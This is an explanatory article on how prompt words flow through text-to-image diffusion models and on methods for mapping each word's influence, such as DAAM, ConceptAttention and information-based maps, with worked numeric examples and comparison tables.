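# Tracing how words in a prompt shape images in text-to-image diffusion models

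## How a text prompt reaches the image

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that generates a picture from a description in ordinary language, called the prompt. Most open text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step. The technique became widely available in August 2022 with the release of Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the model's learned numbers) anyone could download.

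Open weights let a researcher stop a model partway through generating an image, read its internal numbers and change them. If the prompt "a red cube" produces a red ball, those numbers can help show where the error arose, such as in the encoding of the word "cube" or in the image network that received it. Every method for tracing words depends on the route from text to pixels, and the prompt "a red cube" is enough to follow the whole route.

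### From words to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a red cube", which becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". They estimate that the tokenizer of T5, a widely used language model, splits about 32% of the words in the captions of MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. "Housework" and "workhouse" split into the same two tokens. Tracing a word therefore often requires tracing several tokens and combining the results.

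The tokens then go to the text encoder, a language network that developers usually train separately and leave unchanged. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The list of these vectors is the text embedding, the main input that the image network receives from the prompt.

Each vector describes more than its own token because the encoder processes the tokens together. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", in which the vector for "cat" takes in information from "blue". The vector for "cube" can take in information from "red" in the same way, so deleting the vector for "red" does not necessarily delete the redness, some of which may remain in the vector for "cube". This context affects the image only to the extent that the image network uses it.

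The embedding also contains vectors for tokens that the user never typed. CLIP, the encoder of the early Stable Diffusion models, puts a start token in front of every prompt. Stable Diffusion then pads short prompts to 77 tokens. The image network can use the vectors for all 77, even though a prompt like "a red cube" accounts for only a few of them.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the picture called the image latent, which is a much smaller grid of numbers. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses pictures into latents and can expand latents back into pictures. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, about a forty-eighth of the original amount of data.

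To train the image network, developers take a captioned picture, encode it as a latent and add random noise to it. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the text embedding of the caption, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction of it, z_t is the noisy latent, t is the noise level, c is the text embedding, and E is the average over many pictures and noise samples. This objective trains the network to use the prompt, because under heavy noise the latent hardly shows what the picture contains, and a network that uses the caption "a red cube" will predict the noise better than one that ignores it.

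Generation runs the process in reverse. A random-number generator, started from a number called the seed, fills a latent with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the program subtracts part of that prediction, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. Each pass is called a denoising step. Chefer and colleagues use 50 steps, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into the finished picture.

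Different steps affect different aspects of the image. Chefer and colleagues alter the latent only during the first half of the run because they observed that the final steps no longer move objects. Any word that affects the cube's position must therefore do so in the early steps.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX use a variant called rectified flow. As Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConceptAttention*, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between the picture x₀ and noise ε, z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. At t = 0.3, it is 70% picture and 30% noise. The network learns the direction along such lines, and a sampling program follows it from noise to picture. This changes little for tracing words, because the model still updates a latent over a series of steps, and a text embedding still goes into each one.

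### Cross-attention, with numbers

The text enters the image network of Stable Diffusion through an operation called cross-attention. In each cross-attention layer, every position of the image grid takes a weighted mix of information from the text tokens:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of vectors that the layer computes with three learned matrices. Q contains one query for each image position, computed from the network's current representation of that position. K and V contain one key and one value for each token, computed from the text embedding. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score for how well they match. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, because long vectors produce large scores that can push all the weight onto a single token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive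 weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much of each token's value the image position receives.

The following example uses invented numbers, treats "cube" as a single token, and leaves out start and padding tokens. One image position has the query (1, 2, 0, 1), so d = 4 and √d = 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √d | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
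| a | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| red | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (10, 0) |
| cube | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |

To get the weights, softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and divides each result by their sum, 30.2. The position then receives 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.24 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) = (2.4, 6.7). The network applies another learned transformation to this output and adds the result to its existing representation of that position.

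The attention map of "cube" is a picture of the weight for "cube" at every image position, and word heat maps are built from such maps. Two features of the arithmetic limit what a map can mean. First, the weights leave out the values. If the value for "red" had been (40, 0), that token would have contributed 9.8 to the output against 6.7 from "cube", with the same weights. Second, the weights at each position add up to one across the tokens, but a single token's weights need not add up to any fixed total across the positions. Chefer and colleagues point out that a token can therefore go without substantial weight anywhere in the image, in which case its object does not appear.

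Real models perform this operation many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own learned matrices. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, so a run of 50 steps produces 6,400 attention maps for the token "cube" alone. Depending on the layer, a map has 64, 32, 16 or 8 positions a side. Chefer and colleagues average the maps over all heads in the layers with a 16 by 16 grid, which earlier work had found to carry the most meaning. They discard the start token before comparing words because it is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the weight whatever the prompt.

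### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model tends to follow the prompt rather loosely. Nearly all pipelines for Stable Diffusion therefore use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the embedding of the empty prompt, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at one place in the latent the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.26 with it. The guided prediction is then 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.26 − 0.20) = 0.65, whereas if the two predictions were equal, guidance would have no effect there.

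The network can predict without a prompt only because it was trained on some examples without captions. For several versions of Stable Diffusion 1, the developers dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples. Users can also replace the empty prompt with other text, which is how negative prompts work.

Guidance makes it a little harder to trace a word's influence. At every step, it multiplies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt by the guidance scale w, so it also multiplies any effect that "red" has on that difference. A small effect inside the network can therefore become large in the image, and measurements from runs with different guidance scales are not comparable.

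### From the U-Net to the diffusion transformer

The image network of Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Every cross-attention layer computes its keys and values from the same text embedding at every denoising step. The U-Net never updates this embedding, because information passes only from text to image. So even in the last layer, the key and value for the token "cube" are the encoder's output vector for that token, multiplied by that layer's matrices.

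Since 2024, diffusion transformers have largely replaced the U-Net. These networks cut the image latent into patches, treat each patch as a token, and put the image and text tokens into one sequence. Joint attention then applies the formula above to the whole sequence. Helbling and colleagues describe layers in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 that use separate query, key and value matrices for text and image tokens but a single softmax over both. Other FLUX layers process both kinds of token in one shared stream, and *Z-Image* (Z-Image Team, Alibaba, 2025) presents a six-billion-parameter model built entirely from such single-stream layers.

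*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) divides the resulting table of attention weights into four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. Cross-attention in a U-Net corresponds to only one, the block in which image positions draw on text tokens. The other three matter for two reasons.

One is that the text now competes with the rest of the image for each image position's attention. In the worked example, suppose the other image positions add 90 to the 30.2 that softmax divides by. The weight of "cube" then falls from 0.67 to 0.17, and the three words together get a quarter of the total. Real proportions can be similar. For Qwen-Image, a diffusion transformer from Alibaba, Li and colleagues found that image positions give a little under a quarter of their attention to the text side, on average, over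 the 553 short prompts of the GenEval test.

The other reason is that text tokens have queries too, so they take in information from the image and from one another, and each layer passes on updated versions of them. By the thirtieth layer, the vector that started as "cube" has changed and may include information about the partly formed image. At the next denoising step, the text tokens start again from the encoder's output, while the latent keeps its changes. A researcher can still label a column of the attention table "cube", but the label only identifies the word the vector started from. Information can also travel indirectly, from a word into the image, then into a different text token and back into the image. Li and colleagues found a route of this kind in Qwen-Image.

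Besides the token vectors, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 receive one pooled CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt. Helbling and colleagues describe how this vector, together with the noise level, sets the scaling and shifting of activations throughout the network. Attention maps do not show this influence under any word.

### Text encoders and the current open models

Text encoders have grown faster than almost any other part of the pipeline. Spingarn and colleagues report that CLIP has about 124 million parameters, T5 about 11 billion, and the Mistral language model in FLUX.2 about 24 billion. CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, and T5 was trained on text alone. The newest encoders are general-purpose chat models, some of which also accept images.

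| Image model | Image network | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | U-Net | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | diffusion transformer | two CLIP models and T5 |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | diffusion transformer | T5, plus a pooled CLIP vector |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | diffusion transformer | Qwen2.5-VL |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | diffusion transformer | Mistral or Qwen3, depending on the version |

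A chat model expects its input in the form of a conversation, and parts of that format remain in the embedding. Li and colleagues describe the procedure for Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model (Qwen, 2025). The pipeline places a fixed system message and a marker for the user's turn before the prompt. After the prompt, it adds a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. It runs the whole text through Qwen2.5-VL and takes the vectors from the last layer, discarding those for the text before the prompt and keeping the rest. The prompt "An apple" reaches the image network as two prompt tokens followed by five template tokens, which are the same for every user.

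In some recent models, the encoder has more parameters than the image network. MOSS-Image, which a Chinese team released in October 2026, combines a five-billion-parameter diffusion transformer with the nine-billion-parameter encoder Qwen3.5-9B and accepts prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, according to 中华网's *MOSS-Image 是什么？* (2026).

The leading open model changes from month to month. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by chess-style Elo ratings, based on people's votes between pairs of images. In September 2026, Qwen-Image-2.1 led the models with open weights at 1,035 points, ahead of Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 [dev]. Its image component has seven billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). By late November, Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design led with 1,095 points, Faisal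 reported in *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026), though ratings from the two months may not share a scale. The model has six billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use, according to TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026).

Some open image models do not fit the account of denoising given above. According to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, released in November 2026, generates a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, predicting each from those before it, and a decoder then converts the tokens into pixels. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2025) also describes a model that handles both image understanding and generation within one autoregressive framework.

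Closed commercial models are better still. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 led the September list with 1,195 points, 160 more than the best open model. On the usual Elo scale, voters should prefer its picture to the open model's about 72% of the time. But OpenAI, Google and the other vendors don't release their weights. Outsiders can change a word in the prompt and see how the image changes, but they can't read attention weights or alter activations, so they can trace words inside a model only if its weights are open.

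Even among open models, the well-studied ones are not the strongest. Stable Diffusion 1.5, on which much of the early work rests, ranked last of the 165 entries in September, with 455 points. FLUX.1 [schnell], one of the three models that Spingarn and colleagues examined, had 803, and the original Qwen-Image had 888. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they learned from these models applies to the current leaders.

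### Why comparisons need a fixed seed

The simplest way to find out what a word does is to change it and compare the images. This works only if both images start from the same noise, because the starting noise strongly affects composition. With one seed, "a red cube" may produce a close-up on a table, and with another, a small block in a field. If an experimenter generates "a red cube" from one seed and "a blue cube" from another, the images will differ in viewpoint, background and lighting as well as colour, and the experimenter can't tell which differences the word caused. Using the same seed for both keeps the starting noise identical, so only the word changes.

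The model version, number of steps, sampler, guidance scale and image size also have to stay the same, as does anything else that affects the result. Li and colleagues keep the seed and sampler fixed when they replace one prompt's template tokens with another's. The same controls are needed when an intervention leaves the prompt unchanged. Chefer and colleagues run plain Stable Diffusion and their modified version on the same prompts with the same set of seeds, so if an animal appears only in the modified version's picture, the modification caused it to appear.

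Even with a fixed seed, changing one word can alter parts of the image that the word doesn't describe. The new word slightly changes the first prediction, the altered latent goes into the next step, and the differences accumulate, so changing "red" to "blue" can also move the cube. The word does cause that movement for that seed, but it may not with another, so a single pair of images is weak evidence for a general claim. It is better to generate many pairs, using the same seed within each pair and a different seed for each pair, and see which differences recur.

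### What a word can be related to

"What did this word do?" has at least three kinds of answer, and each needs its own methods.

- **A region.** The word had its effect at certain positions in the picture, such as those where the cube stands. Attention maps are the usual starting point.
- **A direction.** Some vector, when one adds it to the text embedding or to the network's activations, changes one property of the picture, for instance from less red to more red. A direction suits words like "old" or "watercolour", which have no outline that anyone could draw.
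- **A neuron or a feature.** A single unit of the network, or a learned pattern across many units, becomes active when the concept is present, and the concept weakens or disappears when a researcher switches it off.

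## Drawing a map of where each word acts

A word's heat map can come from three quantities inside a diffusion model: the attention weights, the attention outputs or the noise predictions. For an image that Stable Diffusion or another U-Net has just generated, the map is usually made by adding up the word's attention weights. In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX, attention outputs give cleaner maps and also work for concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. Noise predictions are suited to testing whether a word adds anything to the rest of the prompt. They work with any architecture, but each word takes many extra passes through the network.

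### Adding up attention weights in a U-Net

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced the standard method for U-Nets, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM). It uses attention weights, which the model already computes while generating the picture. This avoids the problems they found with two older ways of explaining a network's output. One uses gradients and would need a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every denoising step. The other changes the input slightly and compares the outputs, but in their pilot experiments even minor changes gave significantly different images.

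DAAM has four steps:

1. **Collect.** During generation, record the weight that every image position gives to the word, in every cross-attention layer, every head and every denoising step.
2. **Enlarge.** Scale each of these maps up to the size of the finished image. DAAM uses bicubic interpolation, which fills in the new positions smoothly.
3. **Sum.** Add the enlarged maps over all heads, layers and steps. The result is a soft heat map, D.
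4. **Threshold.** To get a region with a definite edge, keep the positions where D is at least a fraction τ of its own highest value: D[x, y] ≥ τ · max D.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. The picture is a four-by-four grid of positions, and the word "cube" has only two attention maps, one fine and one coarse. The coarse map has one weight per quarter of the picture: 0.6 at the top left, 0.2 at the top right, 0.2 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. Enlarging this map copies each quarter's weight to its four positions. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the fine map and the second from the enlarged coarse map.

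| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7** | **0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9** | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Row 2 | **0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8** | **0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0** | **0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5** | 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | **0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5** | 0.2 + 0.0 = 0.2 | 0.0 + 0.0 = 0.0 |
| Row 4 | 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.0 + 0.0 = 0.0 | 0.0 + 0.0 = 0.0 |

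The highest total is 1.0, so τ = 0.4 keeps the six positions in bold. Suppose a person outlining the cube by hand marks the first two columns of rows 1 to 3, also six positions. The two regions share five positions and together cover seven, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 5/7, or 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. With τ = 0.3, the map would keep eight positions, including all six the person marked, and score 75. With τ = 0.6, it would keep four and score 67. Averaging these scores over many words or classes gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual measure of how well a map matches an object's outline.

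### How well DAAM maps match objects

Tang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, with 30 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They generated 100 pictures from MS-COCO captions and another 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random, which describe scenes unlikely to be in the training data. Two annotators then outlined by hand every countable noun shown in each picture. The table gives the mIoU of DAAM and some competing methods.

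| Method | Trained on outlined objects | Real captions, 80 classes | Real captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as the region | no | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| PiCIE + H | no | 31.3 | 25.2 | 34.9 | 27.8 |
| STEGO | no | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | no | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Mask2Former | yes | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
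| CLIPSeg | yes | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |

Mask2Former can label only the 80 object classes it learned, which explains why its score drops so sharply on the full set of nouns. CLIPSeg accepts any phrase and beats DAAM in every column. Among the methods that weren't trained on outlines, DAAM is clearly ahead on the 80 classes, but on all nouns it leads STEGO by only 7.1 points for real captions and 3.8 for swapped ones. The comparison also favours DAAM, since it receives the prompt and STEGO doesn't. Still, Stable Diffusion's maps score about three times as high as a guess that covers the whole picture, even though the model wasn't trained to outline anything. The maps also don't depend much on the scene being plausible.

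Outlines can't be used to test the maps for words like "running", which don't correspond to a definite set of pixels, so the team used human judgement. They sampled 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO, 2,800 in all, and generated an image and a map for each word. Three crowdworkers rated each map on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent", according to how well the highlighted area reflected the word. The crowdworkers could also mark a word as too abstract, and if any of them did, the team dropped that example from the analysis.

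Six parts of speech had enough pairs to analyse, with average ratings from 3.4 to 4.2. Adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns scored close to "good" or slightly above it, while numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". More than 90% of the ratings for the first four were "fair" or better, as were more than 80% for numerals and adverbs. Tang and colleagues point out that these ratings measure plausibility. For example, a map for "quickly" that highlights a runner's legs might explain "running" just as well.

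Because the threshold is a fraction of each map's own maximum, every word gets a region, however little attention it received. In one of the team's examples, a comma has a broad map although its weights are weak. Across 1,000 further prompts, the thresholded maps of unrelated words overlapped with an mIoU of 47.5, compared with 66.6 for pairs of words that refer to the same thing. An overlap of 40 or 50 between two words is therefore normal and is not by itself evidence that the model has confused them. Overlap does rise for similar nouns, such as "giraffe" and "zebra", and the maps of adjectives tend to spread beyond the nouns they describe.

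A DAAM map can show where in a picture "dog" is strongest, but its values can't be compared with those in the "sofa" map to decide which word fits a given spot better. In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) ran DAAM with Stable Diffusion XL on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects. DAAM scored 75.7 out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how well each map ranks positions for its own class. But when they gave each position to the class with the highest value, the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures overlap with the correct outlines, was 5.9.

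### Comparing attention outputs in a diffusion transformer

A researcher can also collect attention weights from FLUX, but only for words in the prompt. Adding a word to the prompt just to map it would change the picture. The ConceptAttention method of Helbling and colleagues avoids this by using extra tokens that take in information from the image without passing any back.

The user supplies a list of single-token concepts, such as "cube", "table" and "sky", and the T5 encoder turns each into a vector. In every layer that keeps separate matrices for text and image, the method computes a query, a key and a value for each concept with the matrices that the layer already uses for prompt tokens, so nothing needs training. Each concept then attends to the image positions and to the other concepts:

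o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x, k_c]ᵀ) [v_x, v_c]

Here q_c is the concept's query, k_x and v_x are the keys and values of the image positions, k_c and v_c are those of the concepts, and o_c is the concept's attention output. The image positions and prompt tokens attend only to one another, as they would without the method, so the picture stays the same. The concept tokens also go through the rest of the layer, so they change from one layer to the next as prompt tokens do.

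To draw the map, ConceptAttention compares attention outputs instead of using attention weights. Each image position also has an attention output, o_x, and a concept's score there is the dot product o_x · o_c. A softmax across the concepts turns the scores into shares, which the method averages over the last ten of the 18 layers. As an invented example, suppose a position has the output (3, 1), "cube" has (2, 0) and "table" has (0, 2). The scores are 6 and 2, so "cube" gets 98% of the position. If the user adds "box" to the list and its output is also (2, 0), "cube" and "box" get about half each. A concept's map therefore always depends on which other concepts are on the list.

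Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs with FLUX.1 [schnell], a version of FLUX that needs only a few steps. They used 4,276 images from ImageNet-Segmentation, most with one central object, and two sets from Pascal VOC. One set has 930 images with a single class each, and the other has 1,449 images, some with several classes. The table gives mean intersection over union (mIoU). DINO is a vision model that takes no text, so it cannot separate named classes.

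| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | VOC, one class | VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention weights | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 [schnell] | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The two FLUX rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same model. Using outputs instead of attention weights adds 11 points on ImageNet-Segmentation and 24 on images with several classes. One likely reason is that outputs include the values, which the weights leave out, but maps made from the value vectors alone scored only 29.7 on ImageNet-Segmentation. Stopping the concept tokens from attending to one another also lowered the score, from 71.0 to 62.0. The team suggests that attention between concepts pushes them apart, so that two of them don't mark the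 same region.

Raw weights can do much better than 59.9 suggests if they come from the right layer. *Seg4Diff* (2025) describes a simpler method for diffusion transformers. It takes the weights that image positions give to each prompt token in one layer and averages them over the heads. If a class name covers several tokens, the method averages their maps too, which also makes sense for a split word such as "cu" and "be". In Stable Diffusion 3, the ninth layer gave the best maps. Different heads in that layer cover different parts of a bear, such as its ears or legs, so averaging them gives a map of the whole animal. Because this method reads the prompt tokens themselves, it is the closer equivalent of DAAM for studying a word that was in the prompt.

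### What a segmentation score measures

ConceptAttention's high scores come from tests on real photographs. The test compresses each photograph into a latent, adds noise up to about the middle of the schedule, and passes it through FLUX with the class name as one of the concepts. The score shows that FLUX represents "dog" at the positions where a dog is, but it can't show what the word "dog" did in a prompt, because no prompt word put the dog into the photograph. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) goes further by running ConceptAttention with an empty prompt, which leaves no prompt word to trace.

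The same limit applies to generated images. By design, a concept token can't alter the image, so its map can't show its effect. The concept "cube" also starts from a different vector than the "cube" in "a red cube", because it was encoded without "red". If the model draws a ball, ConceptAttention can still show whether anything in the picture registers as a cube, but working out why the prompt's "cube" failed takes other methods.

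A map with a neat outline may owe little to its word. *Seg4Diff* includes a test with a prompt made up entirely of padding tokens, which carry no words. Their attention maps still fell on coherent regions, with different tokens covering different objects or parts. Choosing the best-matching of these maps for each object gave an mIoU of 54.9 on Pascal VOC with Stable Diffusion 3. Image positions evidently group by object even when the prompt has no nouns, and any token that attracts attention from one group will get a map shaped like an object.

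Scores also vary greatly with the rules of the test. On Pascal VOC, *Seg4Diff* reports 89.2 for its method with Stable Diffusion 3, while Chakraborty and colleagues measured 46.7 for the same combination. The first test gave the model only the names of classes present in each image and ignored the background, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Comparisons are safe only within one study. Chakraborty and colleagues provide a broad one, with six collections of photographs, from single objects to street scenes:

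| mIoU | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Object | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 5.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 [schnell] | 52.7 | 44.6 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 |

Of the two transformer methods, ConceptAttention scores higher on Pascal VOC and *Seg4Diff* scores higher on three collections with more cluttered scenes, though the two also use different image models. ConceptAttention's score drops to 22.2 on ADE20K, which has 150 classes.

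Chakraborty and colleagues also describe how the maps go wrong. An object's edges can score high while its middle doesn't, and high scores for one concept can spread into neighbouring objects. Classes with similar names get mixed up even when they look quite different. Their remedy, MAVISEG, averages the maps from three denoising steps, adds a comparison with typical visual examples of each class, and uses confident scores to adjust uncertain ones at positions with similar features. These changes raise ConceptAttention's score on Pascal VOC from 52.7 to 57.4.

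Refining the map helps anyone who wants to cut out objects, but its value for tracing words is more doubtful. If the original map marks only the edges of a dog, filling in the middle gives a better outline, but the model may have responded to "dog" only at the edges. It makes sense to keep both the refined and unrefined maps.

### Measuring the change in denoising error

*Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds word maps without using attention. A caption helps the network predict the noise in a picture, so if leaving out the word "cube" makes the prediction worse at some position, the word carried information about that position.

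To map a word, the method adds a random amount of noise to the picture's latent and predicts that noise twice, once with the full prompt and once without the word. It compares the two predictions at every position, repeats this at many noise levels, and combines the results. There are two ways to make the comparison. Write y for the word, r for the rest of the prompt, z for the noisy latent, ε for the true noise and ε̂ for the network's prediction. At position j, the information that y adds is then either of these:

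- standard version: ½ ∫ E[(ε − ε̂(z | r))²_j − (ε − ε̂(z | r, y))²_j] dα
- simplified version: ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(z | r) − ε̂(z | r, y))²_j] dα

The integral runs over noise levels, α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and E is the average over noise samples. The standard version measures how much the squared error falls when the word is present, while the simplified version measures the squared change in the prediction. Suppose that at one position the true noise is 0.50, and the network predicts 0.20 without "cube" and 0.45 with it. The squared error falls from 0.0900 to 0.0025, a difference of 0.0875, while the squared change in the prediction is 0.0625. For an ideal denoiser, the two versions agree on average over many images and prompts. Kong and colleagues prefer the simplified version for maps because it fluctuates less and can't be negative, whereas the standard version can be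 negative when a word makes the picture less likely.

The link with information theory is exact only for an ideal denoiser. Stable Diffusion approximates one, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

The map also depends on what the word is compared with. The formulas above measure what "cube" adds to the rest of the prompt, which is called conditional mutual information. Setting r to the empty prompt instead measures the information the word provides on its own. The two maps can differ sharply. For a photograph whose caption includes both "turboprop" and "airplane", the map for "airplane" on its own highlights the aircraft, but the conditional map doesn't, because "turboprop" already provides that information. An attention map may not show this redundancy. In a picture of a woman in hospital, the attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, although the word had low conditional information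 and removing it left the image much the same.

For abstract words, the unconditional version is more informative. Kong and colleagues collected examples of seven word types other than nouns and found that the conditional values were mostly near zero, since the context usually implies the adverb or preposition. The unconditional maps for adjectives and adverbs highlighted plausible details, and the team judged them better than the attention maps by eye, using ten examples of each type.

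Information maps outline objects slightly less accurately than attention maps. On 6,927 image–caption pairs from MS-COCO, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 100 steps, conditional information scored an mIoU of 33.2, compared with 34.9 for DAAM and 14.9 for a region covering the whole image. The information maps concentrate on distinctive details, such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, and give little weight to the plain skin between them. This lowers their segmentation score, but it isn't a defect if the aim is to find where the word matters. Combining DAAM with the information method's noising procedure, which adds fresh noise to the picture at each sampled level, raised the score to 42.7.

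Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, extend the approach to pairs of words. They split the information that two words give about a position into four parts:

information from both = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

The redundant part is what either word would have supplied alone, and the synergistic part appears only when both are present. For "queen" and "crown", the redundancy map highlights the crown and the face. "Bat" and "baseball" have high synergy because together they indicate that the bat is sports equipment and not an animal. The method is therefore well suited to ambiguous words and to prompts that may contain redundant words. However, calculating redundancy requires the probability of each word, which the method takes from BERT, a separate language model. Part of each result therefore reflects BERT's word probabilities rather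 than the image model's behaviour.

Information maps work with any diffusion model whose noise predictions a researcher can read, whether it is a U-Net or a transformer. Kong and colleagues hope the approach will also work with models available only through an online service, but the service would have to return noise predictions rather than just finished pictures.

### Following the map through heads and steps

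A DAAM map is a sum of thousands of smaller maps, so it can hide differences among them. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", and the picture contained both a live mouse and a computer mouse. The ordinary DAAM map for "mouse" covered both. When they averaged the maps from only the 30 attention heads, out of 128, that respond most strongly to animal words, the result covered only the animal. The 30 heads most responsive to words for electronics highlighted only the computer mouse.

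Selecting heads helps less with ordinary pictures. On 100 images of single animals, with outlines from an automatic segmentation program, the 30 most relevant heads scored an mIoU of 77.7, against 75.4 for all 128 heads and 61.7 for the 30 least relevant. But with the same threshold, 40 heads scored 74.1 and 20 heads scored 70.0, both lower than using all 128. Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same images they tested on, so the small advantage may not carry over to other subjects. Splitting the heads is most useful when the full map covers two places and it isn't clear why.

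Summing maps over steps hides how they change from step to step. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a viewer that keeps the DAAM maps for each step separate. They ran 60 structured prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 30 steps and the same 16 seeds for every prompt. For each step, a timeline shows the entropy of a word's map and the distance between that map and the next one. Entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each position's share of the map's total. If four positions share the attention equally, H is 1.39. If one position has 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. The distance rises when attention moves.

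Below the timeline, the viewer compares two words, A and B, at a chosen step by showing both maps, their overlap min(A, B) and their difference A − B. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map of "apple" sits on the fruit, that of "table" spreads over the surface, and the difference map separates the two. In general, attention was broad and shifting in the early steps, settled in the middle ones, and changed only slightly near the end. The viewer divides each run into four named phases, but Xiao and Legrady chose that number for the interface and don't present it as a property of the model. Eight people tried the viewer in a pilot study and gave its timeline a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. Xiao and Legrady warn that users like these may take the maps as proof of causation.

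Step-by-step maps can also give early warning of a poor image. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that in FLUX the map of an object word such as "cat" usually shrinks to a compact, stable spot within the first steps, but in other runs it stays scattered over irrelevant regions or moves around from one step to the next. The difference is consistent enough for a small network to predict the quality of the final image from the early maps.

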